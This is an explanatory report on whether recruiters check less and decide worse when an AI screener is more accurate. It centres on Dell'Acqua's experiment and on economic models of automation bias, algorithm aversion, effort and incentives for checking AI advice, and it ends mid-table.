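# Do recruiters check less and decide worse with a more accurate AI screener?

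## What the experiment found and the ideas needed to follow it

Many employers use AI software to sort job applications and leave the final decision to a recruiter. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports a test of how the accuracy of such software changes what recruiters do. The test was a field experiment, meaning that the participants were working people doing their usual kind of job. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants for a software engineering job should get an interview. Some saw advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, and others saw advice from an AI that was right about 85% of the time. The recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time on each application and scored lower on one of two measures of their own accuracy.

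The result is clearer for time than for accuracy. The two groups differed by about eleven seconds per application, which is large given that unaided recruiters took about twenty. Binary accuracy counts each interview decision as right or wrong, and the groups differed on it by about one percentage point, which chance could easily produce. The confidence-weighted score runs from 1 to 10, rewarding confidence in right decisions and penalising confidence in wrong ones. Recruiters with the better AI scored lower on this measure, with a difference right at the usual border of statistical significance.

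Retellings tend to omit that the results differ by measure. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026), for example, calls them "clear and striking" without mentioning the difference. In a passage from *Co-Intelligence* quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. But in Dell'Acqua's figures, the recruiters with the better AI did slightly better than the unaided group on both measures, though the differences were too small to rule out chance.

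Dell'Acqua calls the 75% AI "Bad AI" and the 85% AI "Good AI". A third group of recruiters had a perfect AI ("Perfect prediction"), and a fourth worked without AI.

### Why employers keep a person in the process

SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Recruiting was the most common area of HR work to use AI, at 27%, with uses that included extracting information from résumés and matching candidates to jobs. Typically, the software scores each applicant, and a manager looks at the scores before approving or rejecting applicants.

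Firms have several reasons for keeping the manager involved. Dell'Acqua points out that applicants can write their CVs to suit an algorithm, and that workers may have information about a job that the software lacks. There is also a legal reason in Britain, where a decision without "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated and brings extra safeguards. The test in *Meaningful human involvement* (2026), a chapter of a report by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

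All of this assumes that the person catches errors the software makes. A recruiter who approves every recommendation adds salary costs and delay without changing any decisions.

The regulator, the ICO, has doubts about how often recruiters catch the software's mistakes. Its full report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. In one case study, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications and glances at the red ones before rejecting them, so anyone is unlikely to notice if the tool has wrongly marked a good applicant red.

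Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) found something similar when they interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States for *Resume-ing Control*. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they controlled their hiring decisions, but one saw no need to double-check whom her AI filter removed. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of applicants, and she moved them on to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was the one responsible.

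### One hundred applicants

In an invented example, an employer has 100 applicants, each of whom should be either interviewed or rejected. The AI gives wrong advice on 15 of them, so its *error rate*, r, is 0.15, and its *solo accuracy*, the share of cases it gets right when deciding alone, is 85%. A recruiter working without advice gets 70 right, so her solo accuracy is 70%.

Now she sees the AI's advice before she decides. She goes along with it for 80 applicants, which makes her *follow rate* 80%, and decides against it for the other 20. Each of those 20 decisions is an *override*. *Joint accuracy* is the share of the 100 that she gets right with the advice in front of her, and it depends on where the overrides fall. Suppose they fall like this:

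| | AI's advice is right (85 applicants) | AI's advice is wrong (15 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter follows it | 74 right decisions | 6 wrong decisions |
| Recruiter overrides it | 11 wrong decisions | 9 right decisions |

Joint accuracy is 74 + 9, or 83%. A quicker way to calculate it is to start with the AI's solo accuracy, add the good overrides and subtract the bad ones, which gives 85 + 9 − 11 = 83. This works because there are only two options, so an override always turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right one into a wrong one. With the AI, the recruiter did much better than her own 70% and slightly worse than the AI's 85%.

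Of her 17 errors, six came from accepting wrong advice and eleven from rejecting right advice. Both kinds lower joint accuracy, but only rejecting right advice can push it below the AI's own 85%, as it did here. A recruiter who accepts all the advice scores exactly 85%, and the employer loses the benefit of the errors she could have caught.

Whether overriding helps depends on r. At an error rate of 0.15, there are 85 right recommendations for every 15 wrong ones, so the recruiter has to be more than 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one for her overrides to do more good than harm. At an error rate of 0.25 the threshold is 3, and at 0.05 it is 19. More accurate software makes the recruiter's job harder in this sense, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right recommendations that she could wrongly override.

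By the same arithmetic, a less accurate AI leads to better decisions only if it changes this recruiter's behaviour enough to make up for its extra errors. Suppose the AI is wrong on 25 applicants, ten more than before. If she keeps the same habits, catching 60% of its errors and overturning 13% of its right answers, joint accuracy drops from 83% to about 80%. But if the worse AI makes her read more closely, so that she catches 18 of the 25 errors and overturns only 8 right answers, joint accuracy is 75 + 18 − 8, or 85%.

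Follow rates can overstate how much recruiters rely on an AI, because a recruiter can reach the same answer independently. If she never looked at the advice, and her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the two would still agree on about 64 applicants out of 100, because both are usually right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) asks for the person's own answer first and infers nothing from cases where that answer matches the AI's advice. It counts a case as over-reliance only when the person abandons a right answer for wrong advice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had the advice on screen when they decided, so his follow rates include both independent agreement and deference.

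### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a study of hiring, quotes a standard definition by Mosier and co-authors, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

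*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. The software cut errors by 58.8% when it was correct and raised them by 86.6% when it was incorrect.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly, respectively. The gap within each group reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from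 wrong ones.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the outcome. It may also vary with the machine's accuracy, which is the question here. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more such errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

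A recruiter can also accept wrong advice without being biased. She may know that the AI errs on 15 applicants in 100 and judge that finding those 15 is not worth the reading time. This is *effort substitution*, in which people do less work themselves because the AI's work is better. Dell'Acqua gives this kind of explanation for his result, and his recruiters' instructions stated their AI's accuracy. Telling people that the AI makes mistakes might correct misplaced trust in it, but someone who already knows the error rate needs a reason to spend time checking.

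*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, distrust of a trustworthy machine. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they avoid the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. Later work has narrowed the claim. MIT Sloan describes a 2025 meta-analysis that pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. It found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task needed no personal touch, and avoided it when they thought it less capable.

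Kahn and colleagues measured both errors, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, in one experiment. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, and a comparison group of 702 young members of the public in nine countries, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered, received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted errors only where the AI contradicted the first answer, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The restriction to easier rounds matters because someone who cannot check may reasonably follow wrong advice. Rejecting right advice was the more common error.

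The two tendencies are opposites, but one person can make both errors in an afternoon, as the recruiter with the 100 applicants did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Older terms for these errors are misuse and disuse, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to Parasuraman and Riley in 1997.

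### Random assignment, standard errors and p-values

In *random assignment*, a lottery decides which AI each person works with. The groups then differ only by chance in experience, speed and everything else, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the AI. If we compared firms instead, and those with careful recruiters tended to buy better software, we would mistake the effect of the recruiters' care for an effect of the software. A *control group* does the same task without the thing being tested. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, this was the recruiters with no AI. Their results are the baseline for judging whether advice of any quality helps.

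A different sample of recruiters would have given somewhat different numbers. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically change from one such sample to the next. As a rule of thumb, the true value lies within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time. If one group beats another by 3 points with a standard error of 2, the real advantage could plausibly be anything from −1 to 7. Adding recruiters reduces the standard error more than adding applications per recruiter does, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

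A *p-value* is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference between the groups. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, or one in twenty. Between the 75% AI and the 85% AI, the p-value for binary accuracy is 0.52, so luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The p-value for the confidence-weighted score is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which characteristics of the recruiters the calculation adjusts for, and the p-value for time spent rounds to 0.00.

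The chance that an effect is real depends on how plausible it was beforehand as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 95% chance that the effect is real. An experiment with about 45 recruiters in each group could easily miss a difference of a percentage point or two, so a p-value of 0.52 does not show that the two AIs led to equally good decisions.

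## The model of why a better machine lowers the checker's effort

Dell'Acqua derives his prediction from a small mathematical model in which one recruiter chooses whether to read one applicant's application or go by the AI's score. The recruiter is rational, knows how accurate the AI is, and would rather not read. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, had already modelled an employer who invests less in AI reliability to keep a person working. Dell'Acqua gives no numerical example, so the percentages below come from applying his equations to cases invented for this report.

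### The score and the choice

Each applicant is either suitable or unsuitable. Before seeing any information about an applicant, the recruiter puts the chance that they are suitable at p. The AI then gives the applicant a score, s, between 0 and 1. Suitable applicants tend to score high and unsuitable ones low, and how strongly they do so depends on a number, a, which Dell'Acqua calls the machine's precision. The density of a score (its relative likelihood) is a·s^(a−1) among suitable applicants and a·(1−s)^(a−1) among unsuitable ones.

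When a = 1, both expressions equal 1 at every score, so suitable and unsuitable applicants have the same distribution of scores and the AI is useless. When a = 2, the expressions become 2s and 2(1−s), and a suitable applicant is four times as likely as an unsuitable one to score 0.8. As a rises further, suitable applicants' scores move towards 1 and unsuitable applicants' scores towards 0, until in the limit the score alone shows whether an applicant is suitable.

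The recruiter combines the score with her starting belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Her new belief that the applicant is suitable, the posterior P, is

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The same rule is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance that the applicant is suitable divided by the chance that she isn't:

P/(1−P) = p/(1−p) × (s/(1−s))^(a−1)

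The recruiter then chooses whether to read the application. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. Reading always leads her to the right decision, but the effort subtracts C, a number between 0 and 1/2, so reading is worth 1 − C. If she doesn't read, she interviews the applicant when P is above 1/2 and rejects otherwise, and she is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. She therefore does better by reading only when P is between C and 1 − C. With C = 0.1, she reads unless the score makes her at least 90% sure one way or the other.

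Dell'Acqua's lemma is that higher precision pushes her belief towards 0 or 1. Raising a raises P when the score is above 1/2 and lowers it when the score is below 1/2. This follows from the odds formula, because s/(1−s) is above 1 when s is above 1/2, and raising a number above 1 to a higher power makes it larger.

If an employer let the AI decide alone and interviewed everyone who scored above 1/2, the AI's error rate, r, would be 2^(−a), and its solo accuracy 1 − 2^(−a). The 75% AI in the experiment therefore has a = 2, and the 85% AI has a = 2.737. If half of all applicants are suitable, a score of 0.8 from the 75% AI leaves the recruiter 80% sure that the applicant is suitable, and at C = 0.1 she reads the application. The same score from the 85% AI leaves her about 92% sure, so she doesn't read it.

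### Why joint accuracy can fall

Dell'Acqua's first theorem is that a more precise AI can make the joint decisions of person and AI less accurate. In his proof, the recruiter judges every application correctly if the AI is worthless, because she reads them all, or if it is perfect, because she can rely on its scores without reading any. With an AI in between, some scores are extreme enough that she doesn't read the application, and a few of those scores are wrong. Joint accuracy is therefore 100% at both ends and lower in the middle, a pattern Dell'Acqua describes as U-shaped in the AI's precision.

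Raising *a* makes mistakes rarer among the applications she skips, but it also makes her skip more applications. The theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger for a given pair of AIs, so it helps to calculate.

Take p = 1/2. The recruiter rejects without reading everyone who scores below a cut-off t, and interviews without reading everyone who scores above 1 − t. The cut-off comes from setting P equal to C in the odds formula:

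k = (C/(1−C))^(1/(a−1)), and t = k/(1+k)

A suitable applicant scores below t with probability t^a, and an unsuitable one scores above 1 − t with the same probability. Those are the only mistakes, so the joint error is t^a. The share of applications she reads is (1−t)^a − t^a. For the 75% AI at C = 0.1, k is 1/9 and t is 0.1. The joint error is 0.1², or 1%, and the share she reads is 0.81 − 0.01, or 80%.

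| Cost of reading | AI | Share of applications read | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.1 | 75% AI | 80% | 99.0% |
| C = 0.1 | 85% AI | 49% | 98.4% |
| C = 0.3 | 75% AI | 40% | 91.0% |
| C = 0.3 | 85% AI | 20% | 92.9% |

At C = 0.1 the better AI leads to slightly worse decisions. Out of 100 applicants, the recruiter with the 75% AI skips 20 and makes one mistake among them. With the 85% AI she skips 51 and makes about 1.6. Each skipped application is less likely to be a mistake, but she skips two and a half times as many. At C = 0.3 the recruiter was already skipping 60 applications with the 75% AI and making nine mistakes. With the 85% AI she skips 80 and makes about seven.

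The 85% AI gives lower joint accuracy than the 75% AI when the cost C is below about 0.2, and higher joint accuracy when C is above that. The bottom of the U, where joint accuracy is lowest, also moves, from a solo AI accuracy of about 85% at C = 0.1 to about 75% at C = 0.3. Dell'Acqua does not estimate C, so he could not have predicted from his theory whether his two AIs were on the falling or rising side of the U.

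The prediction about effort is much firmer, because in both halves of the table the recruiter reads far fewer applications with the better AI. Someone who accepted all the model's assumptions should therefore have been confident that the recruiters with the 85% AI would read less, but unsure whether they would decide worse.

The possible loss is also small in this version. The recruiter skips an application only when she is at least 1 − C sure, so the joint error cannot exceed C. At C = 0.1, it never exceeds 1.6%.

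Losses can be much larger if the AI gives only a yes or a no, with no score to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. If p = 1/2 and errors are equally common in both directions, her confidence in every recommendation is 1 − r. She reads every application if r is above C and none if r is below it. At C = 0.2, she would read every application with the 75% AI and get them all right, but she would read none with the 85% AI, and joint accuracy would fall to 85%. At C = 0.1 she would read every application with either AI, and at C = 0.3 she would read none with either. In this version, the more accurate AI therefore lowers joint accuracy only if C is between the two error rates.

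### Who loses

The recruiter in the model is better off with the better AI, and her reduced reading is not the lapse that "Falling asleep at the wheel" suggests. At C = 0.1, her accuracy minus her reading costs is 0.990 − 0.080 = 0.910 with the 75% AI and 0.984 − 0.049 = 0.935 with the 85% AI. A more informative score can't hurt a rational user who knows how good it is, because she could always add noise to it to recreate the less informative one.

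An employer who cares about accuracy and ignores the recruiter's effort bears the loss. If the employer paid for her reading time at a rate that matched her dislike of reading, it would also prefer the 85% AI. Whether the theorem describes a problem for a firm therefore depends on how much a wrong decision costs the firm compared with a recruiter's time. In hiring, the gap could be large, because a bad hire costs the firm much more than it costs the freelancer who approved the application.

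*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. A worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI without checking the result, or hand it over and check. The worker and the institution each value success and failure in their own way, and the institution may give only partial weight to the worker's effort. If their interests differ, giving the worker an AI can leave the institution worse off than having no AI, even though every worker is rational and has correct beliefs about the AI. This never happens when their interests coincide.

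### Gaps in the proof

Dell'Acqua's proof doesn't fully establish that the accuracy curve is U-shaped. It shows that accuracy is perfect at both ends and imperfect between them, so accuracy must fall somewhere and rise somewhere, but this doesn't rule out several dips. With p = 1/2 and the costs used above, the curve does have a single dip, so the U shape is correct in that case.

A more serious gap is that the left end of the U disappears when p is too close to 0 or 1. With a worthless AI, the recruiter's belief stays at p whatever the score, so she reads only if p lies between C and 1 − C. Suppose only one applicant in 20 is suitable and C = 0.1. Without useful advice, she is already 95% sure that any given applicant is unsuitable, so she rejects everybody unread and is right 95% of the time.

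A useful AI now makes this recruiter work more, because a high score gives her a reason to open an application she would otherwise have rejected. Moving from the 75% AI to the 85% AI lowers the share of applications she reads from about 12% to about 10%, but joint accuracy still rises from 97.7% to 98.7%. Employers with many applicants and few suitable ones may well be closer to this case than to the even split.

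The formula for joint accuracy also contains a slip. When the posterior is low, the recruiter rejects the applicant and is right with probability 1 − P, but Dell'Acqua's formula uses P, the probability that she is wrong. It then doubles the low-score part to cover the high scores, which works only if the two sides are symmetric, as they are when p = 1/2. His conclusion still holds after the formula is corrected, because the proof relies on the two ends and on the existence of some skipped cases in between.

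### If reading doesn't guarantee the right answer

The model's most important assumption is that a recruiter who reads is always right. Dell'Acqua's own control group is evidence against this, because recruiters working without AI made the right interview decision 72.3% of the time.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a rule that covers a fallible reader. A person can accept the AI's answer or solve the case herself. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving takes effort λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, she accepts the AI's answer when

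P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ+β)

When the reward is 1, the penalty is zero, the effort cost is C and the person is 100% accurate, this becomes Dell'Acqua's rule that people skip the reading when they are at least 1 − C sure. The choice between accepting and solving is older than either paper. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, used it to argue that a slightly less accurate AI can be the better partner if its performance is more predictable. Their argument doesn't depend on anybody slacking.

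If the recruiter's own reading is right 72.3% of the time instead of 100%, and C stays at 0.1, reading is worth 0.723 − 0.1 = 0.623. She therefore reads only when the score leaves her less than 62.3% sure, and then follows her own reading because it is more accurate than the score. Whichever AI she has, she has much less reason to read than she did at 100%.

| AI's solo accuracy | Joint accuracy if reading is always right | Joint accuracy if reading is right 72.3% of the time | Share read in the 72.3% case |
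|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 100% | 72.3% | 100% |
| 60% | just under 100% | 71.3% | 68% |
| 75% | 99.0% | 79.0% | 25% |
| 85% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 12% |
| 95% | 99.1% | 95.5% | 3% |

With the better AI, she still reads only 12% of applications, down from 25%. But joint accuracy rises by eight points, and the reversal between the 75% and 85% AIs disappears. When she skips an application because of a confident score, it is now usually one she would have been more likely to get wrong if she had read it.

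Dell'Acqua anticipates this objection. He writes that he assumed perfect accuracy for simplicity, and that the tension would remain in a more realistic model, with joint accuracy following a J-shaped curve instead of a U-shaped one. The table shows this J shape. Joint accuracy starts at 72.3%, where the recruiter ignores a worthless AI and reads everything. It falls by about one percentage point when the AI is right around 60% of the time, returns to its starting level when the AI is right about 64% of the time, and then climbs to 100%.

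The dip exists because reading applications takes effort. The recruiter skips some applications where her own reading would be a slightly better guide than the score, because the improvement isn't worth the effort. This can happen only where the AI leaves her less sure than reading would, and there are few such cases with a reasonably good AI.

The J therefore still supports the general claim that a better AI lowers joint accuracy somewhere on the scale, but not the specific claim that joint accuracy is lower with an AI that is right 85% of the time than with one that is right 75% of the time. At C = 0.1, that would happen only if the recruiter were right at least 98% of the time when she reads. Recruiters may do better than their average on the applications that are hard for an AI, perhaps because they notice things it can't use, but they would have to do enormously better to support Dell'Acqua's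 case.

The model of Huang and colleagues gives much the same result in a different way. In it, more effort spent checking raises the chance of catching an AI error, but with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task and may still fail. A more capable AI can lower the value of the work to the institution, mainly because workers who are poor at checking stop doing the task themselves. But in the example they plot, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so handing over the task without checking makes the expected result worse. With an AI at 85% and a recruiter at 72.3%, it makes the expected result better.

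Neither version of the model can explain why recruiters with the 85% accurate AI had a joint accuracy of about 74%, on Collins's reading of the results. In the model, a rational recruiter reads only where she expects to improve on the score, so her overrides should not pull joint accuracy below the AI's own. Lower effort also doesn't always outweigh better advice in practice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the drop was too small to cancel the benefit of the better information.

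### Distrust of the AI

Dell'Acqua's second theorem is that algorithm aversion, which he models as underestimating the AI's precision, improves joint decisions. With p = 1/2, a recruiter who underestimates the AI treats every score as weaker evidence, so her belief stays closer to 50% and she reads more. Reading always gives the right answer in the model, so the extra reading can only help. For example, at C = 0.1, a recruiter who has the 85% AI but thinks it is the 75% AI reads 75% of applications instead of 49%, and joint accuracy rises from 98.4% to 99.8%.

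The printed proof doesn't quite work. It requires an AI that leaves the recruiter exactly C sure when the score is 0, but with any AI better than worthless, a score of 0 leaves her certain that the applicant is unsuitable. Using a score just below the cut-off t easily fixes the proof, because a little distrust there is enough to make her read.

A repaired proof still needs p to lie between C and 1 − C. At the earlier employer with one suitable applicant in 20, the AI's high scores are the recruiter's only reason to read anything. If she distrusts the AI completely, she rejects everyone, and joint accuracy with the 85% AI falls from 98.7% to 95%.

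Dell'Acqua points out that his set-up excludes the case where the AI is more accurate than the person and an overconfident person gives it too little weight. That case can arise with a recruiter who is right 72.3% of the time when she reads, and the effect of her distrust depends on how strong it is. Say she has the 85% AI and C is 0.1. If she judges the AI's accuracy correctly, joint accuracy is 86.9%. If she takes it for a 75% AI, joint accuracy rises to 87.4%, because she does some of the reading she would otherwise have skipped out of laziness. If she thinks it is right about 65% of the time, joint accuracy drops to 86.2%, and if she thinks it is worthless, she reads everything and is right 72.3% of the time.

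In other models too, both overrating and underrating the AI can do harm. When Huang and colleagues let workers in their model misjudge the AI, those who overrated it delegated more without checking, and the institution lost out in more cases. Those who underrated it did more tasks by hand, which reduced both the losses and the gains from having the AI. This kind of misjudgement is central to the model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), where it determines whether a more capable AI improves the joint result.

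## Other theories of how AI quality changes human effort

Athey and colleagues used the phrase "fall asleep at the wheel" for this problem in January 2020, two years before Dell'Acqua reported his experiment. In their model, a person does her own research into which choice is best rather than checking the AI's advice, and a better AI gives her less reason to do that research.

### Who has the final say

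The set-up comes from a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole on when a boss should let a subordinate decide. A firm can choose one of several projects or do nothing. One project is best for the firm and another is best for the employee. The rest are bad enough for both that neither would choose without knowing which project is which. In hiring, the projects are applicants and the employee is the manager, whose favourite may be someone who resembles her.

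If the employee's favourite goes ahead, she gets b and the firm gets α. If the firm's favourite goes ahead, the firm gets 1 and the employee gets βb. α and β are at most 1 and measure how closely their interests agree.

Athey and colleagues add an AI that costs nothing to run. With probability E, it learns the value of every project and picks the one the firm prefers. Otherwise it makes no recommendation, so it never recommends the wrong one. The employee chooses her effort, e, before she knows whether the AI has succeeded. The probability that she learns the values herself is also e, and each extra unit of effort is harder for her than the last.

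How hard she works depends on who has the final say. If she has it, learning the values earns her b instead of the βEb she could expect from relying on the AI. If the AI has it, her research matters only when the AI has failed, which happens with probability 1 − E. She works up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it gains:

(1 − βE)b = marginal cost of effort, if she decides

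(1 − E)b = marginal cost of effort, if the AI decides

The left-hand side of each equation shrinks as E rises, so a more capable AI reduces her effort whether she or the AI makes the final decision. Because β is at most 1, she works at least as hard when she decides as when the AI does. A firm might therefore leave the decision to her even if the AI would decide better.

The loss of effort can outweigh the gain from a better AI. Suppose that effort e lowers the employee's payoff by e²/2, b is 1 and the AI has the final say. The employee then chooses e = 1 − E, and the firm's expected payoff is E + α(1−E)². The first term covers cases where the AI succeeds, and the second covers cases where it fails and the employee succeeds. With α = 0.8, the firm's payoff is 0.80 without an AI, falls to about 0.69 at E = 0.375 and returns to 0.80 only at E = 0.75. A firm whose best available AI succeeds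 70% of the time would therefore do better without one.

Closer agreement between the firm and the employee doesn't solve this problem. When α = 1, the employee's favourite option is worth as much to the firm as the firm's own favourite, yet any imperfect AI still leaves the firm worse off than having no AI. Their remaining conflict is over effort, which is a burden to the employee but not to the firm.

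Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may want to make its AI less reliable to encourage effort, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites their model as a reason firms might hold back investment in reliability. But their worked case supports a narrower conclusion, because the firm's payoff is lowest in the middle of the capability range. The firm does best with either the most capable AI it can get or no AI, and it never gains from a *degraded AI*, one deliberately made less accurate or less informative than it could be.

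A degraded AI can be the best choice if the employee keeps making nearly full effort until the AI is quite good. For example, if the marginal cost of effort is −ln(1−e)/10 and α is 0.95, the firm gets 0.950 with no AI, 0.973 with E = 0.6 and 0.964 with E = 0.8. The case for degrading an AI therefore depends on how quickly effort falls as the AI improves, which has to be measured.

The worked case also assumes that the employee always finds the answer without AI. If b is 0.7, so that she finds it 70% of the time, the payoff becomes E + 0.56(1−E)². As E rises, the payoff falls from 0.560 to 0.554, then returns to 0.560 by E = 0.21. Most of the reversal in Dell'Acqua's model also disappeared once the recruiter could make mistakes after reading an application.

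### Four kinds of AI

A recruiter usually has the final say. When the employee has the final say and b is again 1, the firm's payoff is α + βE(E−α). At α = 0.8 and E = 0.4, the payoff is 0.64 if she likes the AI's choice as much as her own (β = 1) and 0.72 if she likes it half as much. The mediocre AI does less damage when she likes its choices less, because she works harder to avoid accepting them.

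This is the reasoning behind the oddest of the four types of AI that Athey and colleagues distinguish:

| Type | Who has the final say | What the firm wants from the AI | When it suits the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement AI | The AI | The best performance possible | The AI is nearly perfect |
| Augmentation AI | The person | The best performance possible | The AI is fairly weak, the person shares the firm's aims, and her effort barely depends on the AI's quality |
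| Unreliable AI | The AI | Less capability than is possible | The AI is fairly strong, the person's aims differ from the firm's, and her effort depends heavily on the AI's quality |
| Antagonistic AI | The person | Choices that the person particularly dislikes | The AI is fairly weak, the person shares the firm's aims, and her effort depends heavily on the AI's quality |

In an article for Stanford's business school (Miller, 2020), Athey gave a hiring example of antagonistic AI. Some managers prefer to hire people who look like them, and an AI trained on their past decisions will probably copy that preference and keep them happy. An unbiased AI would annoy them, and they might read every application to make a case for the person they wanted. They would be working harder, but against the firm's aim of reducing bias. If the firm lets the AI overrule them instead, they lose their motivation.

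Athey and colleagues' formula for who should have the final say has a fraction upside down. With an effort cost of e²/2, the formula implies that the AI should always decide. But when α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and E = 0.5, the firm does better if the employee decides, getting 0.725 rather than 0.70.

### Paying people to check

A firm can also pay people to check an AI's work carefully. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. An employer can often see whether a decision was right but not how carefully someone made it, so it has to reward right decisions. If the AI is nearly always right, someone who never checks it will collect nearly all the rewards.

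Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, lists three ways a rational employer might respond. It could delay adopting advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The magazine also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look for mistakes.

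*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general one. In its model, the AI is wrong with probability r, and a worker who puts in effort e catches an error with a probability that rises with e. In the simplest version, that probability is e itself, and the effort costs her e²/2.

Suppose the employer pays her a bonus, m, for each right decision. She decides wrongly only if the AI errs and she misses the error, so her expected gain is m(1 − r(1−e)) − e²/2. Her best effort is e = m × r, because extra effort can earn her the bonus only in the fraction r of cases where the AI errs.

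To get an effort of 0.5, at which she catches half the AI's errors, the employer therefore has to pay a bonus of 0.5/r:

| Error rate, r | Bonus per right decision | Expected pay per 100 decisions | Errors caught per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 175 | 12.5 |
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 308 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 4,975 | 0.5 |

The effort costs her 0.125 per decision in every row. At r = 0.01, the employer pays her about 400 times that, mostly for decisions the AI would have got right anyway.

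Yin and colleagues prove that under any such linear bonus scheme, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/r. They also state that, for a risk-neutral worker, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/r) under any scheme that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for more right answers. Such schemes include bonuses for passing a threshold, random spot checks and comparisons with other workers. The logarithm grows much more slowly than 1/r. As r falls from 0.25 to 0.01, 1/r rises 25-fold but log(1/r) rises only about 3.3-fold. Both still grow without limit as r approaches zero.

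The impossibility depends on two assumptions. One is that pay can never be negative. At r = 0.01, fining her 50 for each wrong decision would give her the same reason to check as paying her 50 for each right one. A flat fee of 0.375 per decision would cover her expected fines and her effort. Few workers would accept such a contract, but the threat of losing a job or a professional licence has a similar effect.

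The other is the number of decisions that the employer scores together. If that number stays fixed as r falls, pay must grow without limit, but scoring more decisions together makes checking easier to reward. At r = 0.01, a worker who gets a bonus of about 82 only if all 100 of her decisions are right will also choose an effort of 0.5. Her expected pay for the whole batch is then about 50, instead of 4,975.

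A long record is hard to score in hiring, because an employer rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have done well. Yin and colleagues propose paying people to catch planted errors, which are wrong outputs inserted in cases where the employer already knows the right answer.

### Overrating the AI

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Anyan Qi and Mengxin Wang, differs from all of the models so far in that people may not know how good their AI is. In its model, a worker has a fixed number of hours and wants to complete as many successful projects as she can. Each project takes a fixed time to set up, then the AI attempts it, and she reviews the result for as long as she likes. A longer review catches more errors but leaves time for fewer projects.

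Qi and Wang prove that if a reviewer knows the AI's true ability, a better AI never lowers her number of successful projects. She spends less time reviewing each project and takes on more of them. However, the share of projects that succeed can fall.

To see this, suppose that setting up a project takes nine minutes, that one minute of review catches 63% of the AI's errors, and that the worker has 1,000 minutes. If she chooses her review time to maximise successes, the formulas of Qi and Wang give:

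| AI's error rate | Review per project (minutes) | Projects attempted | Successful projects | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.53 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 92.0% |
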